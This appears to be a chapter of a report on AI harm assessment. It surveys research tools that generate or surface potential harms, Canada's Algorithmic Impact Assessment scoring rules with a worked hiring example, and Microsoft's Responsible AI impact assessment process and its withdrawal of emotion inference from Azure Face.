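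They also had reservations. One thought that an applicant's distress came from hiring in general and not from the software. Several worried that AHA! spares people from having to think of harms but leaves them with hundreds to read through. A long list can still be useful inside a company, and one specialist imagined showing an executive 700 legal issues to get extra budget. That might work, although the 700 answers could easily describe the same few problems.

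AHA! also considers only errors, so its grid leaves out harms that a system can cause when it works exactly as intended. For example, a CV assistant could put recruiters out of work, and a dishonest employer could use it to screen out union members.

### Harms shown while a developer writes a prompt

People now often build AI products by writing prompts for an existing model, and many of them have no training in anticipating harm. In *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) found that none of six prompt writers without responsible AI expertise usually considered harms while they worked. Their tool of the same name, built at Google, adds warnings to the window where people write prompts.

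It works in three steps:

1. A symbol shows how closely the prompt resembles, in meaning, any of more than 3,000 news reports in the AI Incident Database.
2. Clicking the symbol opens a sidebar with the most similar incidents, along with possible uses of the product and a harm for each. PaLM 2, a Google language model from 2023, generates the uses and sorts them into intended, high-stakes and misuse.
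3. A further click opens a tree that branches from the product to its uses, from each use to the people affected, and from each person to possible harms. The user can edit, delete and add branches, and rate how severe each harm is.

Starting from uses makes sense, because imagining them was the difficulty participants named most often. PaLM 2 sometimes suggested that a personnel department might use a filter that detects toxic text to screen job applicants. One participant then reasoned that this could hurt a company's efforts to hire a more diverse staff. *ExploreGen* (Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2024) also starts from uses. It generates possible uses of a technology and classifies each by its level of risk under the EU's AI Act. In tests on facial recognition, 25 practitioners rated the classifications as 94.5% accurate, though they were unfamiliar with many of the uses.

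Wang and colleagues tested Farsight on 42 Google employees, most of them engineers or product managers. Each participant first spent ten minutes listing harms from an email summariser without help. Next, they considered the toxicity filter with one of three randomly assigned aids: Farsight, a "Lite" version without the tree, or a document that combined Microsoft's guidance on modelling harms with Google's taxonomy. Finally, they listed harms from an article summariser, again without help. The researchers compared the two unaided lists to see whether people had learned anything that lasted after they stopped using the aid.

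| Aid used in the middle task | Participants | Average change in harms listed without help |
|---|---|---|
| Farsight | 14 | +2.42 |
| Farsight Lite | 14 | +3.00 |
| Guidance document | 14 | −0.14 |

Farsight and its Lite version also did better than the document while people were using them. The 28 participants who tried both the document and one of these tools listed about four more harms per person with the tool. That count includes harms that PaLM 2 wrote if the participant agreed with them and would report them to colleagues.

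Before the middle task, most people began by considering technical faults, such as a wrong summary. Afterwards, more of them began with who might use the product and what could happen to those users. The full version of Farsight had the largest effect on whether people considered those who never use the product, and harms that lead to other harms. People who used the Lite version identified just as many extra harms, so counting harms alone would not have shown the advantage of the tree.

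### Learning from other products' incidents

Farsight's news reports impressed participants least, partly because the incidents were often not very relevant to their prompts. Two texts can use similar words but describe different dangers. In *RiskLens*, Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) tried to find better matches by comparing products and incidents on eight features, including the technology, the industry, the scale of use and the intended users. The system combines these features with similarity of wording and recommends five incidents from a collection of 2,034. It also writes a story about how a similar failure could happen in the new product, rates the risk and suggests mitigations.

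For an email marketing tool called Selzy, RiskLens recommended a case in which researchers used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails. A search based only on wording returned a case in which Amazon's Alexa proposed a dangerous challenge to a user. GPT-4o chose the RiskLens recommendation in 86.2% of 246 such comparisons, and in 85.3% of comparisons for 150 products that postdate the training data.

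GPT-4o had also described the features and scored the examples that taught RiskLens what counts as relevant, so these results partly show that the system learned GPT-4o's preferences. One researcher judged 50 of the comparisons and a second verified the judgements. They agreed with GPT-4o on 86%, which is somewhat reassuring.

The team then asked 21 people, mostly graduate students and researchers, to use RiskLens and say what was missing. Their answers included vulnerable groups, national laws and existing safeguards, and the team added 13 features. The new version won 91.4% of its comparisons against the wording search. But the researchers had also told GPT-4o to judge by the participants' concerns, so the increase may come from the new judging criteria. The participants rated their own plans for assessing risk more highly after using RiskLens, but this is hard to interpret without a control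 group, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge. They also did not compare RiskLens with AHA! or Farsight.

Another approach is to check whether published evidence links a listed risk to the planned use. In *LITMUS*, Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues (2026) built a system at IBM that does this for the MIT repository's 24 subdomains by searching the web for sources for and against each link. They tested it on 200 real incidents, rewritten as plans for an unlaunched product, and on 120 invented pairs of a use and a risk that did not apply to it. They compared it with GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model from 2025, without web search.

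When the question stated that the risk applied, LITMUS raised 33 false alarms and GPT-OSS-120B raised 32. When it stated that the risk did not apply, LITMUS raised 11 and GPT-OSS-120B raised 55. But with that wording LITMUS also missed 23 real risks, up from 4, so its answers depend on the phrasing too. LITMUS's clearest advantage is in its sources, since only 14 of the 75 references that GPT-OSS-120B supplied were correct in every detail the researchers checked.

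Tools that search for evidence can still miss risks. Given a description of software that forecasts house prices, LITMUS found research on highly accurate forecasting models and ruled out unreliability as a risk. The description came from the property company Zillow, which had shut down its home-buying division because of inaccurate price predictions. Tirupathi and colleagues also warn that LITMUS will miss new risks because nobody has written about them yet. Similarly, RiskLens can only recommend incidents that someone has recorded.

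### Models trained on the news

News coverage includes many harms that never become entries in an incident database. In *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024) collected 91,930 English-language articles about AI from 2020 to mid-2023. They used GPT-3.5 to extract 37,689 pairs of AI system descriptions and reported negative impacts. They then used most of these pairs to train GPT-3 and Mistral-7B, a small open model, to generate an impact from a description.

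Allaham and colleagues then compared the trained models with GPT-4 on 514 descriptions. For a driverless car, GPT-4 listed job losses among professional drivers, while the trained version of Mistral-7B listed more accidents. Across all the descriptions, GPT-4 produced no impacts in the categories for the safety of autonomous systems or problems with AI-generated content. They conclude that training on news can cover impacts that a larger model misses.

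The test exaggerates those gaps because it allowed GPT-4 only one impact per description. If a model is asked for one danger of driverless cars, unemployment is a reasonable answer, and the same model would almost certainly include crashes if asked for ten. The output of the news-trained models was also bound to resemble the news more closely, which is an advantage only if the news covers the right harms.

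Allaham and colleagues note that alienation and loss of agency, which appear in Google's taxonomy, were missing from their news data and therefore from the trained models' output. Almost two-thirds of the articles came from the United States and India. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a later study of news from 27 countries, found that societal risks received the most coverage and environmental risks the least, and that the balance varied with an outlet's political leaning. A tool trained on such coverage could reproduce the same emphasis without its users noticing.

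### Asking people who do not build AI

AHA! had already asked members of the public to describe harms, though they may not have been the people most at risk. When asked whether an AI system had ever affected them badly, only 15% of the crowd workers who answered said yes. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*, asked the public who should act on a harm and how, which the language-model tools mostly leave out.

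Forty Americans read short stories, set five years in the future, about harms from generative AI in the news and other media. For each story, they named people or organisations that could prevent the harm and said what they should do. After the researchers merged similar answers and removed those that no policy could bring about, 228 proposals remained. A second group of 86 people rated how much they agreed with each proposal and how high a priority it should be.

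About three-quarters of the proposals gave responsibility to governments, technology companies or news publishers. Participants also named schools and unions, which rules such as the EU's AI Act do not normally make responsible. Raters gave fact-checking the highest priority and bans and strict limits on AI a low one. One proposal, that companies should get users' consent before training personalisation algorithms on their data, came up only once in the first survey, so ranking ideas by frequency would have put it near the bottom. But raters gave it an average agreement of 6.24 out of 7 and placed it among the top priorities for its type of harm.

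The public had less say over which harms to consider. GPT-4 wrote the stories, and the researchers selected ten types of harm, partly based on earlier ratings by other people. Barnett and colleagues preferred stories by a model because those by people tend to mix several harms. Separating the harms made the survey easier to analyse, but real harms are often mixed. The sample was not representative, and some of the proposals were impractical or dangerous, such as having governments punish people for sharing false information. For the CV assistant, a similar survey of nurses and recruiters would be a useful addition to a generated list, especially if they wrote the stories themselves.

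### Whether a longer list means better foresight

People listed more harms after using Farsight, which Wang and colleagues treat as evidence that they had become better at anticipating harm. Seven specialists, four of whom co-wrote the paper, rated the likelihood and severity of 989 harms without knowing which aid people had used to list them. Average likelihood and severity did not change significantly. If the ratings were sound, the longer lists probably contained a greater number of serious harms, because their average severity was about the same.

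But the raters hardly agreed with each other, with an average kappa of only 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. Ratings this noisy could easily hide a real drop or improvement in quality. The study shows that people listed more harms after using Farsight, but not that they became better at spotting important ones.

A longer list can even make things worse if the team can't tell which harms to investigate first. Suppose one list for the CV assistant has 20 harms, of which 4 will happen, and another has 60, of which 6 will happen. If the team has time to investigate only 20 harms and picks them at random, it will find all 4 on the shorter list but, on average, only 2 of the 6 on the longer one.

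Removing repetition is the easy part. Buçinca and colleagues reduced their 4,113 answers to just over 50 kinds of harm, and a team could do much the same. The team would need to take some care, because the same kind of harm can matter more for one stakeholder than for another. For example, damage to one doctor's reputation is a smaller problem than damage to the whole medical profession's reputation.

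Sorting harms by likelihood is much harder. Allaham and colleagues rated at least 91% of the impacts from every model they tested as "very plausible", with a high of 99% for GPT-4, so plausibility barely separates one harm from another. The same was true of the 8,356 workplace scenarios that La Malfa and colleagues generated. LITMUS does not estimate likelihood, and while RiskLens offers ratings of likelihood, harmfulness and urgency, its evaluation did not compare them with what later happened.

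One specialist who tried AHA! wanted severity ratings to help product teams decide which harms to address. Another asked whose values such ratings would reflect. Buçinca and colleagues share the second specialist's concern and advise caution about automating the choice. That is sensible, but a product manager who has two weeks to deal with several hundred harms will still rank them somehow, and may well do it by how easy they are to fix.

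Like a taxonomy, a generated list can also stop people from thinking further. Some specialists wanted teams to start with AHA!, because many teams have no training and struggle to begin. Others wanted teams to think for themselves first, so that they did not just copy the output into a form. Buçinca and colleagues recommend using AHA! mainly as a second check. The Farsight study gives some evidence that such tools don't stop people from thinking, since people listed more harms without help after using the tool. However, they did so in the same session with a researcher watching, and busy engineers who have seen the same warning symbol every day for six months may behave differently.

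Most of the models in these studies are old. AHA! used GPT-3 in 2022, Farsight used PaLM 2, and RiskLens, published in 2026, used GPT-4o, a 2024 model. None of these evaluations repeated the AHA! or Farsight experiments with a current model. Newer models would probably describe more specific harms and follow longer chains of consequences. They might also estimate likelihood better, but testing that would require recording their predictions before a system launches and comparing them with what happened after.

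None of the studies followed a real product to see whether a generated list changed its design or delayed its launch. The closest evidence comes from the Farsight sessions, where several participants suggested safeguards for the toxicity filter, such as human review and a way to appeal. After seeing the harms, one participant said they would reconsider whether the filter was worth developing.

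## Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which turns answers into a score

Canada's federal government uses a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment to decide how much scrutiny a system needs before launch. Officials answer questions about the planned system, and their answers add up to a score that places it in one of four levels, each with its own mandatory safeguards. Federal departments must complete the assessment under the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a set of binding rules that the government launched in 2019.

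The directive covers software, including simple rule-based programs as well as AI, that makes or supports an administrative decision, meaning one that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which maintains the questionnaire, gives examples that include eligibility for benefits, entry to Canada and hiring for the public service. A federal department using the CV assistant to hire nurses would therefore need an assessment, but a private hospital using the same software would not.

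### Who answers, and what they publish

The assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, a senior civil servant, is responsible for the assessment. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, last updated in May 2026, recommends a team that understands the clients, the data, the business process and the system's design. The team must also consult the department's lawyers. It completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, to check that the answers describe the system as built. The department then publishes the final results in English and French on the government's open-data website. It must review them on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

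The assessment has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives their wording. Officials state whether the algorithm is a trade secret, whether it will be hard to explain, and whether they have checked for variables that could stand in for protected characteristics such as race. They say how long the effects of a decision could last and whether they are reversible. They also rate the possible effects on people's rights, dignity, health and finances, and on the environment, from "little to no impact" to "very high impact". The mitigation questions cover whom the department consulted, what records the system keeps and how clients can challenge a decision.

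### The scoring rule

Answers to the risk questions add up to a raw impact score, and answers to the mitigation questions add up to a mitigation score. The table shows the current maximums, with invented scores for a department that plans to use the CV assistant.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | CV assistant (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 11 |
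| Decision | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 31 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 30 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** | **96** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 | 5 |
| De-risking and mitigation measures | 37 | 67 | 57 |
| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** | **62** |

If the mitigation score is below 80% of its maximum, the final score (called the "current score") equals the raw impact score. If the mitigation score is 80% or more, the department deducts 15% from the raw impact score. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum of 169, determines the level.

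The level determines the safeguards. The duties below come from the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the government amended in June 2025. The proposed wording of the amendments, in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the minimum numbers of expert reviewers, the rule on who makes the final decision, and the approvals at Levels III and IV. It removed an option that let departments publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting experts.

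| Level | Share of maximum | Points | Peer review | Final decision | Approval before launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: little to no impact | 0–25% | 0–42 | None | System may decide | None in 2023; assistant deputy minister proposed |
| II: moderate | 26–50% | 44–84 | At least one expert | System may decide | None in 2023; assistant deputy minister proposed |
| III: high | 51–75% | 87–126 | At least one expert | A human must decide | Deputy head of the department |
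| IV: very high | 76–100% | 129–169 | At least two experts | A human must decide | Treasury Board |

When a score falls between the percentage ranges for two levels, as 43 and 86 points do, the level depends on rounding. Other duties increase with the level. From Level II upwards, for example, the department must analyse how the system could affect different groups, and staff training becomes more demanding. Some duties apply at every level, including testing for bias, monitoring results and telling clients how to challenge a decision.

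### How one point changes the level

The CV assistant's mitigation score is 62 out of 77, or 80.5%, so the 15% deduction applies. Its final score is 96 × 0.85 = 81.6 points. That is 48.3% of 169, which puts the assistant in Level II.

If the department then discovers that its records don't show which version of the assistant ranked each applicant, it loses one point. The mitigation score falls to 61, or 79.2%, and the deduction no longer applies. The final score is now 96 points, or 56.8%, which puts the assistant in Level III. The deputy head has to approve it, and a human has to make the final decision about each applicant, whereas at Level II the assistant could have rejected nurses on its own.

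Any mitigation score below the 80% threshold, from 0 to 61 points, earns no deduction, and any score from 62 to 77 earns the same one. The deduction changes the impact level only for raw scores of roughly 44 to 49, 87 to 99 and 129 to 149. A system with a raw score of 110 drops to 93.5 but stays in Level III, so its department gains nothing from the deduction. The deduction would lower the level of a system with a raw score of 96, so a department with 61 mitigation points for that system has a strong reason to find one more.

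A department can qualify for the deduction without consulting anyone, because measures other than consultation are worth up to 67 points, five more than the deduction requires. The deduction can also replace one kind of protection with another. In the example, good records and an appeal process help exempt the department from the rule that a human must decide, but an appeal helps only nurses who know about it and have time to use it.

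### Who chose the weights

The Secretariat weights each question by how much risk it adds or reduces. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, staff set the points by judging each question's relative significance. The weights are therefore policy judgements rather than estimates based on data about how often such systems had harmed people.

In 2018, Corriveau, a government lawyer advising the Secretariat, described scoring as "currently our greatest challenge" in *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment*. Corriveau wrote that the team had developed two scoring systems and that neither was optimal. The plan at the time was to score each answer in five separate categories: effects on people and businesses, effects on government operations, complexity, data management and procedural fairness. Corriveau also wanted to run as many real cases as possible through the questionnaire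 to check whether the levels matched what people expected. That is a sensible test of construct validity, provided the people judging the cases have not seen the scores.

### Adding unlike harms

The current rule adds all the points together, so a point for damage to someone's health counts the same as a point for using data from several sources or for a project being under intense public scrutiny. Damage to health is a harm, but using several data sources is at most a hazard, and public scrutiny may reflect the government's exposure to criticism more than danger to clients.

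Because the score is a single total, a low score for data can offset a high score for harm. A system that got all 52 points for impact and all 8 for the type of decision, but none anywhere else, could have irreversible, permanent and very severe effects. It would still score only 60 out of 169, or 36%, and belong to Level II. A system with no points in those two areas and full marks in the other four would score 109, or 64%, and belong to Level III. Neither system is likely to exist, since software that makes life-changing decisions usually handles personal data as well, but the same arithmetic applies to ordinary cases.

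The directive's 2023 text described the levels by their effects on people and the environment. It said that Level IV decisions often lead to impacts that are "irreversible and perpetual". The fourth review proposed adding the system's context and data to these descriptions so that they would match the questionnaire more closely. This would describe more accurately what the score contains, but it would also change the definition to fit the score, when the mismatch could have been a reason to change the weights.

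The worst area could instead determine the level, much as the worst severity determines Eticas's grade. Good data management could then never offset a severe effect on health. But most systems that decide on benefits or immigration would probably reach the top levels, because nearly all of them can seriously harm someone. If every project needed the Treasury Board's approval, ministers would have less time for the ones that most deserved it. It might be better to keep the sum but set a minimum level for any system with very high impact on rights or health.

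Some uses may be unacceptable whatever their total score. A total can't rule them out, because enough low scores on other questions will always bring it down. The fourth review proposed that the government define such uses in a separate policy, such as taking police action against people based only on a predicted probability of crime.

The questionnaire is also weak on small harms that add up. Officials state what proportion of clients the system will be applied to, but not how many people that is. They would give the same answer for a program used on all 500 applicants for a rare permit as for one used on all five million recipients of a benefit. Most of the impact questions concern effects on individuals, and they ask how large an effect could be but don't ask separately how likely it is. If forty departments bought the same CV assistant, each would assess only its own use, and no form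 would cover the combined effect on a nurse whom all forty turned down.

### Departments score themselves

The department that wants the system also fills in the form, and it has an incentive to score low because a higher level means more work and a more senior signature. Under the guidance, officials who do not know an answer should "select the lowest score option". This is strict for mitigation questions, since an unknown safeguard earns nothing, but for risk questions it gives unknown risks the lowest score. A department that has never looked into how long a wrongful rejection affects a nurse's career would have to record the effects as brief. The 2025 wording offers "unsure" as an answer to a few questions, including whether the training data contain biases that could lead to discrimination, but most risk questions do not have that option.

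An older version of the Government of Canada's online form, the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, displayed the scores and the level, and departments could use it as many times as they needed. Corriveau had wanted the scores to be visible so that teams could see where their risk came from and how to reduce it. A team with 61 mitigation points would also see that it was one point short. A conscientious team would add the missing record, but another might gain the point by interpreting a question more generously.

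Peer review is the main check on a department's answers. The Government of Canada's *Complete the review checklist* tells reviewers to consider whether the documents support the answers and whether any discrepancies point to a different level. But Level I requires no peer review, so if a department underestimates a system's risk enough to place it at Level I, the review that could catch the mistake is not required. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps manage employment insurance claims shows how little Level I required under an earlier version of the rules. The system had a raw impact score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29, which earned no deduction. The score may be right, but the rules required no peer review, no analysis of effects on different groups and no notice to clients.

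Official reviews have fixed some gaps. The third review, which the Government of Canada (2023) presented for consultation, found that the directive required departments to test their data for bias but not the model. The 2023 directive requires both. To "increase and verify" compliance, the fourth review proposed that the assistant deputy minister approve each assessment and send the Secretariat a summary of how the system meets the directive before launch. This would give outsiders a named person to hold responsible, though that person's own programme would be the one seeking to use the software.

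### What published assessments reveal

*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) examined the published assessment of a tool that reads and assesses employee reviews. It found little discussion of why the tool might have undesirable effects. The form began with yes/no questions that seemed subjective, such as whether the stakes of the decision were very high, and left no room to explain the answers. Its questions about training data covered only the general type of data. The form's 2025 revision addresses much of this criticism. It drops the question about stakes, asks officials to justify their impact ratings, and asks whether the training data represent the clients. The explanations are probably more useful to outside readers than the points, because readers can check the reasons officials give.

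The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, a 2024 study based on interviews with officials, found that assessments improved when people from different specialisms worked on them together. The World Privacy Forum counted only 22 published assessments by August 2024, more than four years after the directive began to apply to new systems, and nearly half concerned the immigration department. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) analysed 409 systems in a federal register of AI. The public can therefore see scores for only a small part of the government's AI. The gap does not measure how many departments broke the rules, because the register includes systems outside the directive's scope.

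Higher impact levels may also add less protection than they appear to. Daly (2023), in *Mapping Artificial Intelligence Use in the Government of Canada*, found that federal technology rarely, if ever, replaced human decision-making. If a recruiter already signs off every rejection, moving the CV assistant to Level III adds little beyond the deputy head's approval. The 2024 proposal would go further than sign-off by requiring humans at Levels III and IV to review the system's recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness.

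The published results make it hard to tell whether a score ever stopped a project. Departments have to publish the final version of the assessment before a system goes into use, so a project abandoned after a bad first score might have no public record.

### The case for a crude score

A company form that gives no score can describe a system's harms in more detail, but it leaves reviewers to decide what should follow. Canada's directive fixes the consequences before anyone fills in the form. A programme manager whose system scores 57% would break the directive by skipping a peer review to save time. The points only have to sort systems into four groups, so many errors in the weights don't change the outcome. Errors matter when a system scores near a boundary, and the government could reduce them by replacing the deduction that applies all at once at 80% with one that grows gradually.

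Publishing the assessment makes its score easier to challenge. Corriveau expected standard results to let researchers and campaigners compare which decisions departments were automating. Comparisons over time need care because the questionnaire has grown since 2024, from 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions to 65 and 41. Within one version, though, a nurses' union could compare the CV assistant's answers with those for another hiring tool. If it disputed an answer, such as a claim that wrongful rejections are easy to reverse, it could work out whether correcting that answer would put the assistant in a higher level.

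## Microsoft's impact assessment, from possible harms to launch decisions

At Microsoft, a product team fills out a form describing how a planned AI system could affect people, and certain answers bring extra duties regardless of the rest. For example, if the system could affect someone's access to a job, the team must report it to the Office of Responsible AI, which centrally oversees the company's most sensitive uses of AI. Microsoft doesn't add up points, so good data management can't offset that answer the way it could under Canada's scoring rule.

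In June 2022, Microsoft released the three documents that guide this process. The *Responsible AI Standard, v2* (2022) sets 17 goals for AI systems and lists the steps for meeting them. Teams record their assessment in the *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* (2022), and the *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Guide* (2022) gives them prompts and examples.

Microsoft has since "re-engineered" the Standard, according to its latest *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (1 September 2026). One chapter of the new version covers AI that Microsoft develops, and another covers AI applications from other companies that Microsoft deploys. Some requirements apply to every model, platform service or application, and others only in particular scenarios, such as AI agents. Version 2 is therefore out of date, although it explains in more detail who must do what. The public template and guide follow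 version 2's goals, so a Microsoft team may now fill in a different form.

### Filling in the template

Suppose a team at Microsoft were building the CV-screening assistant. It would start by listing the intended uses, those it designs and tests for, and specifying a user, a task and a setting for each. The guide tells teams to separate uses with different purposes, because these will probably lead to different harms. The CV assistant has two intended uses. Recruiters use the ranking to decide which CVs to read, and the summaries to decide whom to interview. The team would answer the next eight questions once for each intended use. It would also list unsupported uses, such as choosing which staff to make redundant, and possible misuses, such as screening out union members.

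For each intended use, the team explains how the system will solve the problem. Microsoft calls this fitness for purpose, and much of it is construct validity. Under the 2022 Standard, the team must document how well a model's output represents the concept it is meant to represent. For example, a ranking of nursing applicants trained on past hiring decisions may reflect former recruiters' tastes better than it reflects who would make a good nurse. The guide accepts many kinds of evidence, from experiments to marketing reports, so a team could support its explanation with quite weak evidence.

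Next, the team lists stakeholders and the potential benefits and harms for each. The guide has ten prompts for identifying stakeholders. Six cover people who deal with the system directly, including its users, the people it evaluates and anyone who might deliberately misuse it. The other four cover people it affects indirectly, such as family members, bystanders and communities. For the CV assistant, these could include patients on an understaffed ward. To find harms, the team works through prompts based on the Standard's goals. The guide also suggests imagining a very negative news story about the system.

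Later questions cover failures and misuse. Here, a false negative is a good nurse whom the assistant ranks too low, and a false positive is a poor candidate whom it ranks too high. The team considers whether either error would hurt marginalised groups more. It then gathers all the harms in one table, matches each to a goal where it can, and adds its first ideas for mitigation. Some rows for the CV assistant might look like this:

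| Potential harm | Matching goal | Initial mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses who trained abroad miss interviews | Allocation of resources and opportunities | Compare how often each group reaches the top fifty, then adjust the model |
| Summaries praise women for temperament and men for competence | Minimising stereotyping | Swap the names on CVs and compare the summaries |
| The ranking copies former recruiters' preferences | Fitness for purpose | Check rankings against later performance in the job |
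| Recruiters stop checking summaries against CVs | Human oversight and control | Link each statement in a summary to a line in the CV |
| Forty hospitals turn away the same people | No close match | Discuss with reviewers |

The Standard's fairness goals compare demographic groups, so they don't cover an applicant whom forty hospitals reject for the same odd reason. Microsoft is well placed to notice this harm, because all forty would be its customers. But the impact assessment template has no question about how many people the system will affect, and its harms table has no columns for likelihood or severity.

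### How an answer triggers action

Nine of the 17 goals apply to every AI system, and the rest depend on what the system does. The CV assistant informs decisions about people, affects access to employment, describes people in words and may work worse for some groups. Each of these adds a goal. The privacy, security and accessibility goals also apply, which makes 16. The one that doesn't apply covers systems that pass for a human or produce realistic images, audio or video. A team that marks a transparency or fairness goal as not applicable has to explain why.

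Once a goal applies, the team must complete its requirements, but it keeps a lot of freedom. For example, under the goal on allocating opportunities, the team itself sets the maximum difference between the rates at which groups receive an opportunity. Suppose 800 applicants trained locally and 200 trained abroad, and the top fifty includes 46 from the first group and 4 from the second. The rates are 5.75% and 2%, a gap of 3.75 percentage points. The assistant fails if the team has set the maximum at 3 points but passes if the maximum is 5, even though applicants who trained abroad are only about a third as likely to reach the top fifty.

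A failure doesn't necessarily stop the launch. The team has to reconsider the design and try to reduce the gap, then document any "justifiable factors" behind the remaining gap and tell customers about it. That is more disclosure than many buyers of hiring software could expect, but an applicant would have to rely on the hospital to read the documentation and act on it.

The CV assistant would also need a Sensitive Uses review. This applies when the use or misuse of a system could do any of the following:

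- affect a person's legal position or life opportunities, including employment
- cause someone significant physical or psychological injury
- restrict or undermine a person's human rights

A "yes" to any one of the three triggers is enough for review. A team led by Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, reviews such technologies before release, according to *New York Times* reporting summarised in Slashdot's *Microsoft Plans To Eliminate Face Analysis Tools in Push for 'Responsible AI'*. All three triggers concern harm to an individual, so a system that does a little harm to a great many people could meet none of them.

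Several people can hold up or restrict a system under the 2022 Standard, at different stages:

| Situation | What has to happen | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| The team has completed the assessment | Approval before development starts | Reviewers chosen under the division's own rules |
| The system falls under a Restricted Use | The team follows the limits on that use | The Office of Responsible AI defines these uses |
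| The system meets a Sensitive Use trigger | The team reports it and meets any extra requirements | The Office of Responsible AI |
| Tests of human oversight miss their release criteria | A plan for managing the gap until the team can close it | The team and its reviewers, plus the Office for Sensitive Uses |
| A Sensitive Use with special quality requirements fails its own evaluation | A decision on how to proceed | The Office of Responsible AI |

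The last row is the clearest case of someone outside the product team making the decision after a failed test. For ordinary systems, a missed criterion for human oversight leads to a plan, and the Standard doesn't rule out launching while the gap remains. Sign-off on the template requires even less. At minimum, the product manager verifies that the assessment is complete. Reviewers confirm only that people with different expertise worked on it, so they could sign honestly even if they thought the harms were unacceptable.

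Microsoft's design guidance has a stricter rule. In *Types of AI harm*, a product that scores 0 or 1 for preventing overreliance fails automatically, however well it scores on everything else. A CV assistant would fail under this rule if its confident summaries discouraged recruiters from reading the CVs.

The assessment continues after launch. The 2022 Standard requires teams to update it at least once a year, whenever they add an intended use, and before each new stage of release. They also repeat many of the tests on a schedule they set. If the gap between nurses trained locally and those trained abroad later grew beyond its limit, the team would have to agree on a plan with its reviewers and the Office of Responsible AI. Before launch, the team has to document how long it would take to switch off a feature or return to an earlier version.

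### Emotion inference in Azure Face

The best-documented decision under this process concerns Azure Face, which was already on sale. This cloud service lets customers' software detect, analyse and recognise faces. One feature was meant to infer a person's emotional state from their face. In June 2022, Microsoft announced that it would retire that feature, along with others that inferred gender, age, smile, facial hair, hair and makeup.

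Crampton explained the decision in *Microsoft's framework for building AI systems responsibly* (2022). Experts inside and outside the company had raised privacy concerns and pointed out that scientists don't agree on what emotions are, and that inferences may not carry over from one use, region or demographic group to another. The guide illustrates the measurement problem with smiling, which is outward behavior rather than an internal state like emotion. According to The Independent's *Microsoft retires controversial AI that can guess your emotions* (2022), the company said the technology could expose people to stereotyping, discrimination or unfair denial of services. For example, an employer might have used it on recorded interviews and marked down applicants who did not look enthusiastic.

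Crampton presented the withdrawal as part of bringing Azure Face into line with the Standard, and said the Standard's fitness-for-purpose goal now helps the company check validity from the start. Under that goal, if evidence refutes a system's fitness for an intended use, Microsoft can stop promoting the use and warn customers, fix the problem, or discontinue the system. A fix was hardly possible here, because better software would not settle what a facial expression reveals. New customers lost access to the features on 21 June 2022, and existing customers had until 30 June 2023.

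Microsoft restricted access to facial recognition itself. In a post by Sarah Bird, who worked on Azure AI, the company announced that new customers would have to apply for access and that existing ones had a year to get approval. Microsoft based this approach on its earlier handling of Custom Neural Voice, a service that creates a synthetic copy of a person's voice. After a Sensitive Uses review, it had limited who could buy the service, defined acceptable uses and added technical checks to confirm that the speaker was taking part.

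The company also kept some of the retired face features for accessibility tools such as Seeing AI, an app for people who are blind or have low vision (Fortune, 2022). The exception is consistent with Microsoft's process, which assesses uses rather than technologies. The scientific doubts about reading emotions from faces still apply to such an app, though an error there is less likely to lead to someone losing a job.

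This case shows that the process can end in a withdrawal, but it's weak evidence that the process catches harms before launch. Activists and academics had criticised such tools for years, according to Jordan News' *Microsoft plans to eliminate face analysis tools in push for ‘responsible AI’* (2022), a reprint of the *New York Times* story. Customers could confirm that the features were gone, but only Microsoft knows how much of the decision was due to its own assessment and how much to the critics.

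Microsoft also decides which products to restrict. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.), a privacy group in New York, welcomed the withdrawal. But S.T.O.P. (2022) also called on the company to stop selling its Domain Awareness System policing software.

### What Microsoft reports, and what others can check

The number of reviews has grown quickly. Microsoft says it has handled more than 1,900 Sensitive Use cases since 2019, nearly a quarter of them (more than 450) between July 2025 and June 2026. More than 30% of that year's cases involved AI agents or similar autonomy, and nearly 30% involved systems built for particular customers. In the same year, nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features went through pre-release review, or about ten every working day. The two totals may overlap, since a generative AI product can also be a Sensitive Use.

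These figures measure workload. The report's section on release decisions doesn't give the number of systems that reviewers refused, delayed or restricted, so readers can't tell how strict the office was in its more than 450 reviews.

The report's case studies show more clearly what reviews can change. Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars in Microsoft's office software, needed a Sensitive Use review because it can act for its user. It now asks for approval before sending or changing content, unless the user's instructions already allow it. It also refuses to evaluate an individual employee's performance or to profile people by protected characteristics. Microsoft released it to a limited group in March 2026 and more widely in June. The company says tests showed "a higher degree of resistance" to attacks and harmful output, but the case study includes no figures.

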